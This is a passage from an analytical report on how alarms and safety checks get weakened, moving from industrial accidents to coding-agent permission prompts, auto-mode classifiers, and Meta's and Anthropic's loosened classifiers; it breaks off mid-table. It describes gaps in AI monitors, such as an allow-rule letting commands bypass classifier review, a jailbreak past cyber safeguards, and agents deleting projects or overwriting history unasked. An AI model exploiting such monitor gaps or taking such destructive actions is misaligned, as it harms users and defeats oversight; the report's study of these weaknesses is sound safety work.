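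Williams said the setting was widely known. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he had seen it on a computer display about a year before the explosion and reported it to his supervisors, who told him the orders were to leave it that way. Beahm, a legal writer, quotes him as saying that the explanation came from the offshore installation manager down.

Williams believed that a fully working system would probably have sounded an alarm before the explosion. Fox News reported that workers instead had to raise the alarm over the loudspeakers. Transocean, which owned the rig and employed Williams, disputed this account. It released statements from crew members who had heard alarms, and part of an April inspection report that found no gas detectors faulty or inhibited.

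Both accounts could be partly true, since a detector can work normally while the general alarm fails to respond to it. *Critical Alarms*, an article in the maritime trade publication gCaptain, argues that inhibiting an alarm on this kind of system turned off only the automatic responses. The alarm still sounded on the bridge, where two people on watch could wake the others. If so, managers had replaced an automatic siren with one that depended on a person's decision. That would prevent false alarms at night, but in a real emergency it would delay the siren while someone worked out what was happening.

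The testimony is good evidence of what Williams saw and what he says his supervisors told him, but it doesn't show how much earlier an automatic alarm would have sounded or how many of the 11 workers it would have saved. Williams also testified while the inquiry was still under way and Transocean was facing lawsuits, so his account should not be read as a finding about the cause.

### Which changes were silent

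The four cases differ in how openly people weakened the alarm and whether anyone reconsidered the decision.

| Case | What changed | Who knew | What happened before the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | One-second delay before emergency braking | Uber's developers | Uber kept the delay as part of the design, without adequate risk assessment |
| Guam | No warnings within 54 nautical miles | Several FAA offices | Inspectors recorded it once, and nobody followed it up |
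| Fort Totten | Staff stopped heeding alarms | The staff concerned | The settings stayed the same |
| Deepwater Horizon | No automatic general alarm | Rig managers and Williams, by his account | Williams objected, and supervisors kept the setting |

None of these changes was a secret kept by one person. Uber's delay was the most thoroughly documented, as engineers had built it in with exact limits and a stated purpose. For Guam, the FAA had no record of the original agreement but did have an inspection report that mentioned the result. On Deepwater Horizon, anyone who looked at the right screen could see the setting. Fort Totten was the only case in which no settings had been changed.

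Knowing that an alarm had been weakened was not enough to get it restored. The FAA's inspectors recorded that the warning system was suppressed, but in a way that indicated to their colleagues that no action was needed. Williams raised the problem with people who could have fixed it but, he says, had already decided not to. In both cases, a setting that someone had chosen for convenience had become the system's normal state, so restoring the alarm would have required a new decision.

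There is also no sign that anyone in the four cases measured beforehand what the weakened alarm would miss. All four weakenings were therefore silent in at least one respect, by the definition used for AI monitors. The FAA simulated the low-altitude warning only after the crash, and Volvo did the same with its emergency braking. Both used data from the actual accidents, but either could have run a similar test earlier with an invented flight or pedestrian.

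### What accident reports leave out

These cases are in the record because people died, so they are a poor guide to how dangerous it is to weaken an alarm. Suppose 1,000 sites have the same warning system, 900 of them have weakened it, and 1% of sites in each group have an accident. Although the accident rate is the same in both groups, nine of the ten accident reports will describe a weakened alarm, and a reader could easily conclude that weakening it was deadly. To compare the rates, the reader would need to know how many sites had weakened the alarm and had no accident, and accident reports do not contain that number.

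The four cases are even more selective than this. Each was chosen for having both an accident and a neglected or weakened alarm, so they cannot show what share of accidents involve such alarms. They also leave out cases in which a false alarm itself caused harm. Being hit from behind was already the most common kind of crash for Uber's cars. If Uber had not added its delay, investigators might instead have written about a test car that was hit from behind after braking hard for a hazard that did not exist.

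Hindsight also makes the alarm look more important than it did at the time. After the Guam crash, investigators knew which warning to look for and could calculate that it would have come 64 seconds before impact. In 1995, FAA staff saw only a long series of warnings about planes that then landed safely. Richard Nagareda, a law professor quoted in a PBS report on Deepwater Horizon, described how plaintiffs can use the idea that "if something bad had happened, it must have been preventable". Investigators may be inclined to think similarly, particularly since part of their job is to recommend improvements, and it is easier to turn an alarm back on than to prevent fatigue in captains.

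The NTSB partly guarded against this by ranking causes. It did not name a weakened alarm as the main cause of any of the three accidents it investigated. At Tempe and on Guam, a person had made a serious error before the alarm could have helped, and the alarm was one of several defences that failed. Nobody can therefore say how many lives a fully working alarm would have saved, although the alarm still mattered because its purpose was to catch such errors.

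The reports are much better evidence of how weakening happens than of how often it does harm. Because investigators could demand documents and question staff, they established that a temporary fix on Guam had lasted two and a half years despite two inspections. A count of alarms or a survey of controllers would probably not have uncovered that.

After the Guam accident, the FAA rechecked the low-altitude warning at all 193 sites that had it and flew test aircraft at 23 of them. The checks found weakened warnings that had not led to a disaster. At Fayetteville, North Carolina, staff had not adapted the settings to a new radar. At Florence, South Carolina, the test flights revealed a suppressed area that nobody had known about. Earlier inspections of new radars entering service did not have to cover the warning system, so the gap at Florence could have remained unknown until an aircraft flew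 too low there.

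## Usage data and surveys on coding agents

The FAA had to inspect its sites one by one to find out where staff had weakened the low-altitude warning. A company that makes a coding agent can count weakened checks more easily, because it can record which prompts users approve and which rules they set. In 2026, Anthropic published several counts for Claude Code. They cover people working on their own projects, but Anthropic released them while promoting a classifier to replace the prompts. The counts don't include users' reasons, so researchers have asked developers directly.

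### Approvals, rules and bypasses

When Anthropic first described auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most permission prompts, it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, it reported 97%. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if 97% of requests are acceptable, someone who reads every one carefully will also approve 97%. Anthropic notes that, by contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. But rejecting a plan is often closer to editing a draft than to stopping something dangerous. According to *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's product documentation, a user who turns down a plan chooses to keep planning and tells Claude what to change. The study of 1,053 testers is better evidence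 of inattention, since most of them approved a clearly dangerous command.

Settings are easier to interpret, because users have to do something to change them. Anthropic published these figures in August 2026, and the first dates from June:

| How users loosened the check | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote an allow-rule for shell commands by hand | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Bypassed all prompts or chose "don't ask again" for a shell command, at least once | 62% of users |
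| Started with permission checks bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

Not all of this behavior is reckless. The 62% includes anyone who once chose "don't ask again" for a harmless command. The 25% is a share of sessions, not people, and some of those sessions may have run in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it.

Broad allow-rules are more worrying. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. If these are shares of all active command-line users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they are shares of the users with a rule, about a quarter of active users had a broad one. Even at the lower figure, many people had given up most of the protection.

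The share of users with a hand-made rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) suggest one reason in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They reviewed 21 agent products, 15 of which used approval prompts, and observed that each "always allow" click widens what the agent may do, while the products have no principled way to narrow it again. Because old rules stay in place, the share of users who have one can rise even if nobody becomes less careful.

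Whether people keep oversight also depends on the settings a tool offers. Trębacz and colleagues write that until April 2026, Codex users could choose only between frequent approval requests and full access. Users who could not tolerate the requests had to give up oversight altogether.

Experienced users also check less than new ones. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises an earlier Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, in which users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time and users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Anthropic called this a "steady accumulation of trust", but fatigue would produce the same increase. The increase would also appear if people who dislike automatic approval use the product less and seldom reach 750 sessions.

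*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same analysis found experienced users interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This can catch an agent that is gradually going wrong, but it comes too late when a single command deletes something.

### How one rule removes most of the protection

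Claude Code compares each command with the user's allow-rules to determine whether to ask for approval. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" permits nearly everything the prompts were meant to check, since a Python program can read files, delete them, send them elsewhere or start other programs.

A rule can let an agent run any command that starts with "python" without a prompt. The number of prompts that remain is then a poor measure of protection, because the commands that no longer trigger one include some of the most powerful. If a third of the agent's commands start with "python", the rule removes a third of the prompts, and the user, who still gets prompts for other commands, may reasonably feel that two-thirds of the protection is left.

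Bypassing all checks is more visible than adding a broad rule. Claude Code's status bar shows when permissions are bypassed, but a user with a broad rule still sees that manual mode is on. If a manager asks whether the team uses manual approval, the careful programmer and the one with the Python rule will both truthfully say yes. A broad rule is therefore more likely than a full bypass to become silent detuning, even though nobody has hidden anything.

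### The classifier that replaced the prompts

Anthropic responded by letting a classifier decide instead of the user. By late November 2026, interactive terminal sessions on every plan started in auto mode unless a user or administrator had chosen otherwise. In this mode, a fast filter screens the agent's riskier actions, and a slower reasoning step reviews the ones the filter flags.

Auto mode suspends broad allow-rules, such as the one for Python, because they would let commands skip the classifier. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Before version 2.1.236, Claude Code didn't suspend rules for the Monitor tool. Monitor runs its commands through the shell, so a rule allowing the whole tool approved those commands without review.

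The second look cut false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but it raised the miss rate on the 52 real overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%. It dismissed about 95% of the filter's false alarms and about 11% of its correct alarms about overreaching. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data, it raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) and the agent overwrites the project's history, the classifier might treat the request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

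Whether auto mode weakens the check depends on what the user did before. Anthropic calls it a substantial improvement for people who had bypassed every prompt, and "arguably a regression" for people who approve each action carefully. The usage figures suggest that the first group was large, but they can't show the size of the second, because people who review actions carefully can have the same approval rate as people who don't.

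### What happens after a block

The agent gets the reason for a block and an instruction to find a safer way and not try to get around the block. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action.

Auto mode pauses and the prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and users can't change these limits. But approving the prompted action switches auto mode back on, so the fallback depends on the same kind of prompt that users approve 97% of the time.

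According to Anthropic's first account, Claude Code ended a run that reached the limit if no user was present to ask. By late November 2026, it still refused the action but let the agent continue. This keeps a series of false alarms from ruining an overnight job, but it also gives an agent heading towards a harmful result more attempts. Whether the change counts as detuning depends on whether any of those attempts succeed.

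Anthropic also cites its customer Gusto, a payroll company that adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass checks entirely. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure alone can't support that. At a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, with independent errors, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions would include a block even if the classifier never stopped anything harmful.

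### An independent test with unclear requests

Anthropic's published error rates come from a classifier that ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model. A newer version that ran on Sonnet 5 did much worse when *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* tested it on ambiguous requests. In such a request, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that they mean only their own.

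In this test, Claude Code's checker blocked 11 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (46%) and 19 of 52 that stayed within it (37%), a difference that could be due to chance. The checkers in Codex and Qwen Code missed even more of the out-of-scope actions, 93% and 80% respectively.

These rates don't represent ordinary use, because the benchmark deliberately leaves the limits of each task unclear. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a person with the same information would also have had to guess the rule.

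The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" figures differ slightly from the first run because a checker doesn't always give the same result twice. Both kinds of error fell, and raising a threshold can't reduce both. Much of the annoyance that leads people to loosen a check may therefore come from the check lacking information about what they want. However, the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would write less complete ones.

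Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the checker cut Claude Code's misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but this drop overstates the improvement. The model refused all 197 requests for a second look, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134, more than users would tolerate for long.

### Harm in flagged sessions

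Anthropic estimated how much damage agents do under each arrangement, which error rates don't show, by looking at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity grade of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live customer database.

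Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested. This is the only published comparison of the two modes in real work. The difference is large, but it has several possible explanations.

Users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so people who followed that advice used manual approval for their riskiest work. Auto mode might look safer only because people used it for safer work. Manual approval might also look safer than it is, if the people who kept it were more careful in general.

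Counting only flagged sessions can also give the wrong answer about which mode has more harmful sessions overall. Suppose the safety systems flag 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, and that the rest contain no serious harm. There would then be 6.3 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 under manual approval and 7.2 in auto mode, the reverse of the order among flagged sessions. Anthropic didn't publish how often it flagged each kind of session. For the order to reverse, auto mode sessions would have to be flagged about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That is a big difference but not implausible, since auto mode lets agents work for longer.

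The manual mode total also depends on whether the grading model counted a user's approval of a harmful command as a request for it. If it did, it would have excluded many harmful actions from that total. People could have checked a random sample of the grades, without knowing which mode each grade came from, to show how far the model's judgement affected the result.

The comparison also doesn't give a figure for sessions in which users had bypassed every check. Many people worked that way, and for them auto mode's value depends on how much harm it prevents compared with no check at all.

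### Automatic approval in incident reports

Public reports of problems offer evidence from outside the companies. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which coding agents had misused files or could have done so. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. The researchers labelled 100 by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

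Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for a sound decision. Some cases involved both. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. As with the suppressed warnings on Guam, the change also removed protection it wasn't meant to remove, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

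The 80 cases can't all be assumed to have caused harm, because only 158 of the 290 reports described confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness that hadn't yet caused damage. Zhong and colleagues blamed the model in 168 reports and the agent software's own protections in 218, with some reports counted under both because a report can have several causes.

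The incident reports don't show how much automatic approval raises the risk. Estimating that would require comparing how common it is in incidents with how common it is in ordinary use. Similar rates would suggest that it adds little risk. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reports, and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with checks bypassed, but these figures aren't comparable because they cover different products and periods and use different definitions. People may also be less willing to post about a loss if they had switched off the protection themselves.

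The 31 cases of uninformative prompts suggest that careless users are only part of the problem. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Reading the prompt closely reveals little about what will run, so an allow-rule for such commands may remove less protection than it seems to. The reports also describe software that repeatedly offered to run a failed command outside its sandbox, until users disabled the sandbox entirely.

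### What developers say about their reasons

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them, and 21% that they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

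Several interviewees named interruption as a reason. One said that approving requests defeats the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another called reading each request exhausting, and a third said there were too many to go through. Others were hurrying to meet a deadline or trusted the sandbox around the agent, and one said "I stopped caring" after seeing so many similar requests.

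The interviews support the idea that frequent, harmless prompts lead people to weaken the check, but they can't show how often people weaken it for that reason. The survey measured something similar only for the agent's reasoning text, which 42% said they sometimes skipped or read less of because of time, fatigue or too much information.

In the survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 22% refused to give blanket permission at all. If people act as they say, approval fatigue should do less damage when commands are obviously risky than when they look routine, but the results from the 1,053 testers give reason to doubt that.

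Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action. Of these, 64% of developers often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions than other developers. Among them, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers can reread code changes, which stay on the screen as a list, but to judge a command they have to predict its effect in the middle of other work.

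Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless, but the result gives little reason to expect that warnings alone would make them more careful.

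In this survey, developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand, but the correlation was weak (0.22). The survey had no question about why people approved actions without close review. It also had none about allow-rules, so it couldn't identify people who no longer see the prompts.

People's reports of their own carefulness may be unreliable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. People have a reason to describe themselves as responsible, and someone who approves requests without thinking may not remember doing it. A third admitted becoming less careful, which Salerno and colleagues suspect is an underestimate. Both groups of researchers also recruited volunteers, who may have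 stronger opinions about agents than most developers do.

Self-reports are more useful than click logs for learning users' motives. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because users may approve requests out of habit or to meet a deadline. Some proposed permission systems would learn from a user's past decisions. If fatigue had led the user to approve requests without reading them, such a system would turn those approvals into a standing rule and stop asking for permission.

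## Companies that loosened their own classifiers

Unlike a programmer who adds a broad allow-rule on one computer, a company that changes its own classifier changes the check for all its users at once, and most of them won't notice. The company can learn far more about the effects than a user can, because its staff can review past alarms and test the new version on known harmful cases. Outsiders depend on what it chooses to publish. Two cases are unusually well documented: Meta's changes to moderation on Facebook and Instagram in 2025, and Anthropic's changes to the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 from June 2026 onwards.

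### Meta's push for fewer mistakes

Meta's classifiers mostly check what people post rather than what an AI system does, but they raise false alarms in the same way. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It would keep searching for illegal and very harmful posts but rely more on users' reports for less severe violations.

Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It was removing millions of items a day that month, and even two million would mean 200,000 daily mistakes at the lower estimate. Precision of 80% to 90% would be excellent for a monitor that looks for rare threats, but at Meta's volume it still left many people with wrongly removed posts. EFF (2025), a US digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging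 had caused mistakes, and mentioned a report that some of them had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content.

Meta responded by auditing its automated systems. If a system made too many mistakes, Meta switched it off while working on it. It also raised thresholds and, in some cases, required several layers of review before a removal. These changes are all forms of detuning, but Meta also gave other classifiers additional signals to make them more accurate. It didn't name the systems it had switched off or report in its later summaries whether it had switched them back on.

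Mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By August they had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

A company can make fewer mistakes by removing fewer posts, without getting any better at judging them. Suppose it removes 1,000,000 items and 15% of the removals are wrong. If it then removes half as many with the same accuracy, mistakes fall from 150,000 to 75,000, but correct removals also fall, from 850,000 to 425,000. Meta did act on fewer items in a range of policy areas, and it found a smaller share of them before a user reported them. It attributed both declines partly to the changes.

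Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the company's first worldwide precision figures. More than 90% of removals were correct on Facebook, and more than 87% on Instagram. This is a modest gain over the 80% to 90% implied by the December 2024 estimate. If the share of wrong removals fell from 15% to 10% while the number of mistakes fell by 75%, total removals must have fallen by about 62% and correct removals by 60%. The real figures could be quite different, since the 75% applies to the United States and the precision figures to the whole world. But a good part of the fall in mistakes probably came from removing less.

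Precision is also a convenient figure for a company that has loosened its monitor, because raising the threshold usually improves precision, and precision doesn't count the harmful posts that the company left up.

### What stayed on Facebook

Meta publishes an estimate of prevalence, the share of content views that go to posts that break its rules. The estimate is based on labelled samples of content, so it includes violations that the classifiers missed. It gives outsiders some view of what gets through, but it isn't a miss rate, because prevalence rises when people post more harmful material even if the classifiers catch the same share.

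In early 2025, the measured prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed this to a spike in such posts in March. Violent and graphic content rose more, and the company has explained its later movements in several different ways:

| Quarter | Violent content on Facebook | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (starting point) |
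| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher again | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and workflows for the reviewers who label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta admitted in the table's second-quarter explanation that its effort to reduce false alarms had let more violent content through. It wrote that it had since taken steps to limit the increase, including better guidance for enforcement. Few companies have publicly drawn such a direct link between loosening a classifier and what users then saw.

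That effect cannot be tracked past the third-quarter change. Measured prevalence was about twice as high as at the start of the year, but an unknown part of the rise came from reviewers labelling the samples differently. Meta could have estimated that part by having the retrained reviewers relabel an older sample. Better training for labellers had already caused one such break in the series, raising the measured figure for violent content in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024).

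According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), adjustments to automatic detection cut the prevalence of violent content by about a fifth in one quarter at the end of 2025, which suggests that detection settings matter a good deal. The company reported no lasting rise in mistakes over the same period, though a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

Meta also announced in that report that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. This could make the samples larger and the labels more consistent. But if the AI that measures prevalence makes the same errors as the AI that removes posts, the prevalence figures will omit harmful posts that both classify as harmless.

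By mid-2026, average precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in half a year, which Meta attributed to using large language models to close gaps in enforcement. A better detector should lower prevalence without reducing precision. But the precision figure covers all kinds of content, so Meta may still have removed more harmless nudity.

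### The dispute over Meta's figures

SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. The fall in removals supports this. SMEX also objects that the January changes altered what counts as a violation, so later figures aren't comparable with earlier ones. This objection is strong for hate speech, where Meta had relaxed its rules, because posts it now permits no longer count towards prevalence even if just as many people see them.

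SMEX is less convincing when it suggests that weaker enforcement would itself hide violations from Meta's prevalence figure. Meta estimates prevalence from labelled samples, not from what its classifiers flag, so a harmful post that a classifier leaves up should raise the estimate.

An average can also hide harm to particular groups. According to SMEX, the LGBTQ+ advocacy group GLAAD reported a noticeable increase in harmful content aimed at LGBTQ+ people and other marginalised groups. SMEX also says the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warned that harmful but legal posts could stay up longer where few users report them, and asked for figures that can be compared over time.

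Meta argues in its own reports that mistakes fell sharply while prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of content. It describes the choice as a balance, since overly broad enforcement frustrates people who have done nothing wrong. For teenagers, it kept automatically hiding less severe content such as bullying. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't address the objection about changed definitions.

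Meta wanted to permit more speech as well as make fewer mistakes, and it changed its rules and its classifiers together. A company with accurate classifiers might have made some of the same changes, so the case doesn't show that false alarms alone lead companies to loosen monitors.

### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic started from the opposite position, with a classifier it knew would raise too many alarms. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of one model on June 9. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, to a small group that defends important computer systems.

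When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback and notifies the user each time. At launch, fallbacks happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but most requests about biology and chemistry triggered one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company blocks some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls a safety margin. Classifiers make errors near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, so some harmful requests would get through if the company only blocked requests past the point where harm begins. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that the classifiers would miss fewer harmful requests.

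The fallback makes a wide margin easier to justify, because an answer from a somewhat weaker model inconveniences the user less than a refusal. Suppose it inconveniences the user a tenth as much. Under the earlier rule for choosing the best threshold, the example monitor's threshold would then drop from 3.29 to about 2.52. Recall would rise from 39% to 68%, and the false positive rate from 0.05% to about 0.6%.

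According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal after a false alarm unless they set up the less disruptive fallback. Anthropic wrote in the same document that it had prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and would improve precision later.

The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends this order of work. It argues that users were never going to get the model without safeguards, so the realistic alternative to falling back to the weaker model in 5% of sessions was using it in all of them. This is persuasive in the case of most users, but biologists, who got the weaker model for nearly every question, gained very little from the launch.

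### Hidden safeguards become visible

Fable 5 had another safeguard that users could not see. It deliberately weakened the model's answers to requests for help developing the most advanced language models, because Anthropic was worried about speeding up rival developers whose precautions might be weaker. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original text of the system card, which said the safeguard would "limit effectiveness", for example by modifying the prompt, instead of switching to another model.

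Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers and developers began protesting within hours of the release. Anthropic had estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but critics objected more to the secrecy than to the amount of traffic affected. The company apologised the next day and promised to make the safeguard visible.

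Anthropic hid the safeguard partly because of false alarms. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let it launch quickly "with very few false positives". After the change, flagged requests went visibly to Opus 4.8. Goldman quotes a spokesperson warning that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers.

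Nobody outside Anthropic could check the claim of very few false positives, because users had no way to recognise one. mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that users can work around a mistaken refusal they can see, but can't detect a silently weakened answer. The company would therefore have received few complaints about individual errors, however many it made. The target was also hard to define. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the border between frontier development and other AI research, including safety research, is extremely blurry.

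Anthropic recorded the change in a dated log at the front of the system card and listed the passages it had rewritten. This is much better than replacing the text without notice. But the log contains no estimate of how many more false positives the visible version would cause or how much it would catch.

### The stricter cyber classifier

The next change made the safeguards more sensitive. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 stayed offline for nearly three weeks.

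Anthropic considered the miss minor. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish the size of the increase.

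The 99% figure is recall on one technique. At launch, the old classifier flagged 407 of 410 attempts, also above 99%, in a benchmark of how well a model can write software exploits. The Amazon researchers still found a request that it let through. A classifier can therefore have nearly perfect recall on a fixed set of tests and still miss requests that the tests don't contain.

This episode is an exception to the theory of drift, in which the people who set the threshold deal with the false alarms while other people suffer from the misses. Here a single miss, which Anthropic described as fairly harmless, took the company's newest product off the market. Once a miss had hurt Anthropic itself that much, the company accepted more false alarms.

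### The retrained biology classifier

By August the pressure came from users again. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on August 7 that a new classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now help users with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and give healthcare workers more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, which by then was the newer Opus 5.

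Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. This is more work than raising a threshold, and it could well have produced a better detector. Anthropic wrote that the new version was better at telling harmless requests from those that could be used for either good or harm.

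But the company also narrowed the safety margin. Its diagram shows the new classifier allowing requests that fell inside the old margin. In June, Anthropic had justified the wide margin as a way to reduce misses. By the same reasoning, a narrower margin should increase misses unless the classifier has improved enough to compensate.

The text of the announcement doesn't include a miss rate. Anthropic said only that it had verified the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research. "Generally" could mean 99% of the time or 80%, and that difference matters a great deal when the requests are for help with biological weapons.

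The 85% figure doesn't show whether the new classifier still catches as many harmful requests, because it counts all fallbacks, including correct ones. Suppose 1,000 biology requests include 10 harmful ones, and the old classifier sent all 1,000 to the weaker model. After an 85% cut, 150 fallbacks remain, which could include all 10 harmful requests or only 5 of them.

Anthropic has also begun to relax biology safeguards only for professionals it has vetted, through its Life Sciences Verification Program. If vetting works, harmful requests should be rarer in this group than among the public, so the same formula as before justifies a higher threshold for the group. The public version can then keep its margin.

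### Both kinds of error in one document

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Fable 5.1, covered both false alarms and misses by the model's cyber classifiers. The classifiers "fully saturate" a test made up of harmful examples, meaning that they reached its ceiling. They blocked significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5's classifiers had, but more than those of the less capable Opus 5. The card gives the exact rates only in charts. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking.

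The best published evidence in this case that a detector improved is that false alarms fell while recall stayed at the ceiling. But a test at its ceiling can't reveal differences on harder cases. The test of requests to find vulnerabilities has two other limitations. Anthropic drew the sample from traffic that its own monitoring probes had picked up, so harmful requests that the probes missed could not enter it, and Anthropic used a language model to grade the sample.

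Anthropic had also changed what it wanted to block. Fable 5.1 helps any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have and attackers often don't. It still refuses to look for them in compiled programs. Anthropic has good reasons for this distinction, but it affects the figures. The system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", so blocking the same request can go from correct to a false positive when the company changes its intention. Recall on harmful examples could then stay at 100% while the classifier lets through requests that it used to stop. SMEX objected to Meta's prevalence figures for the same reason.

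The system card has no matching section on the biology classifier. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

### Threshold or detector

| Change | What the company altered | Published on false alarms | Published on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
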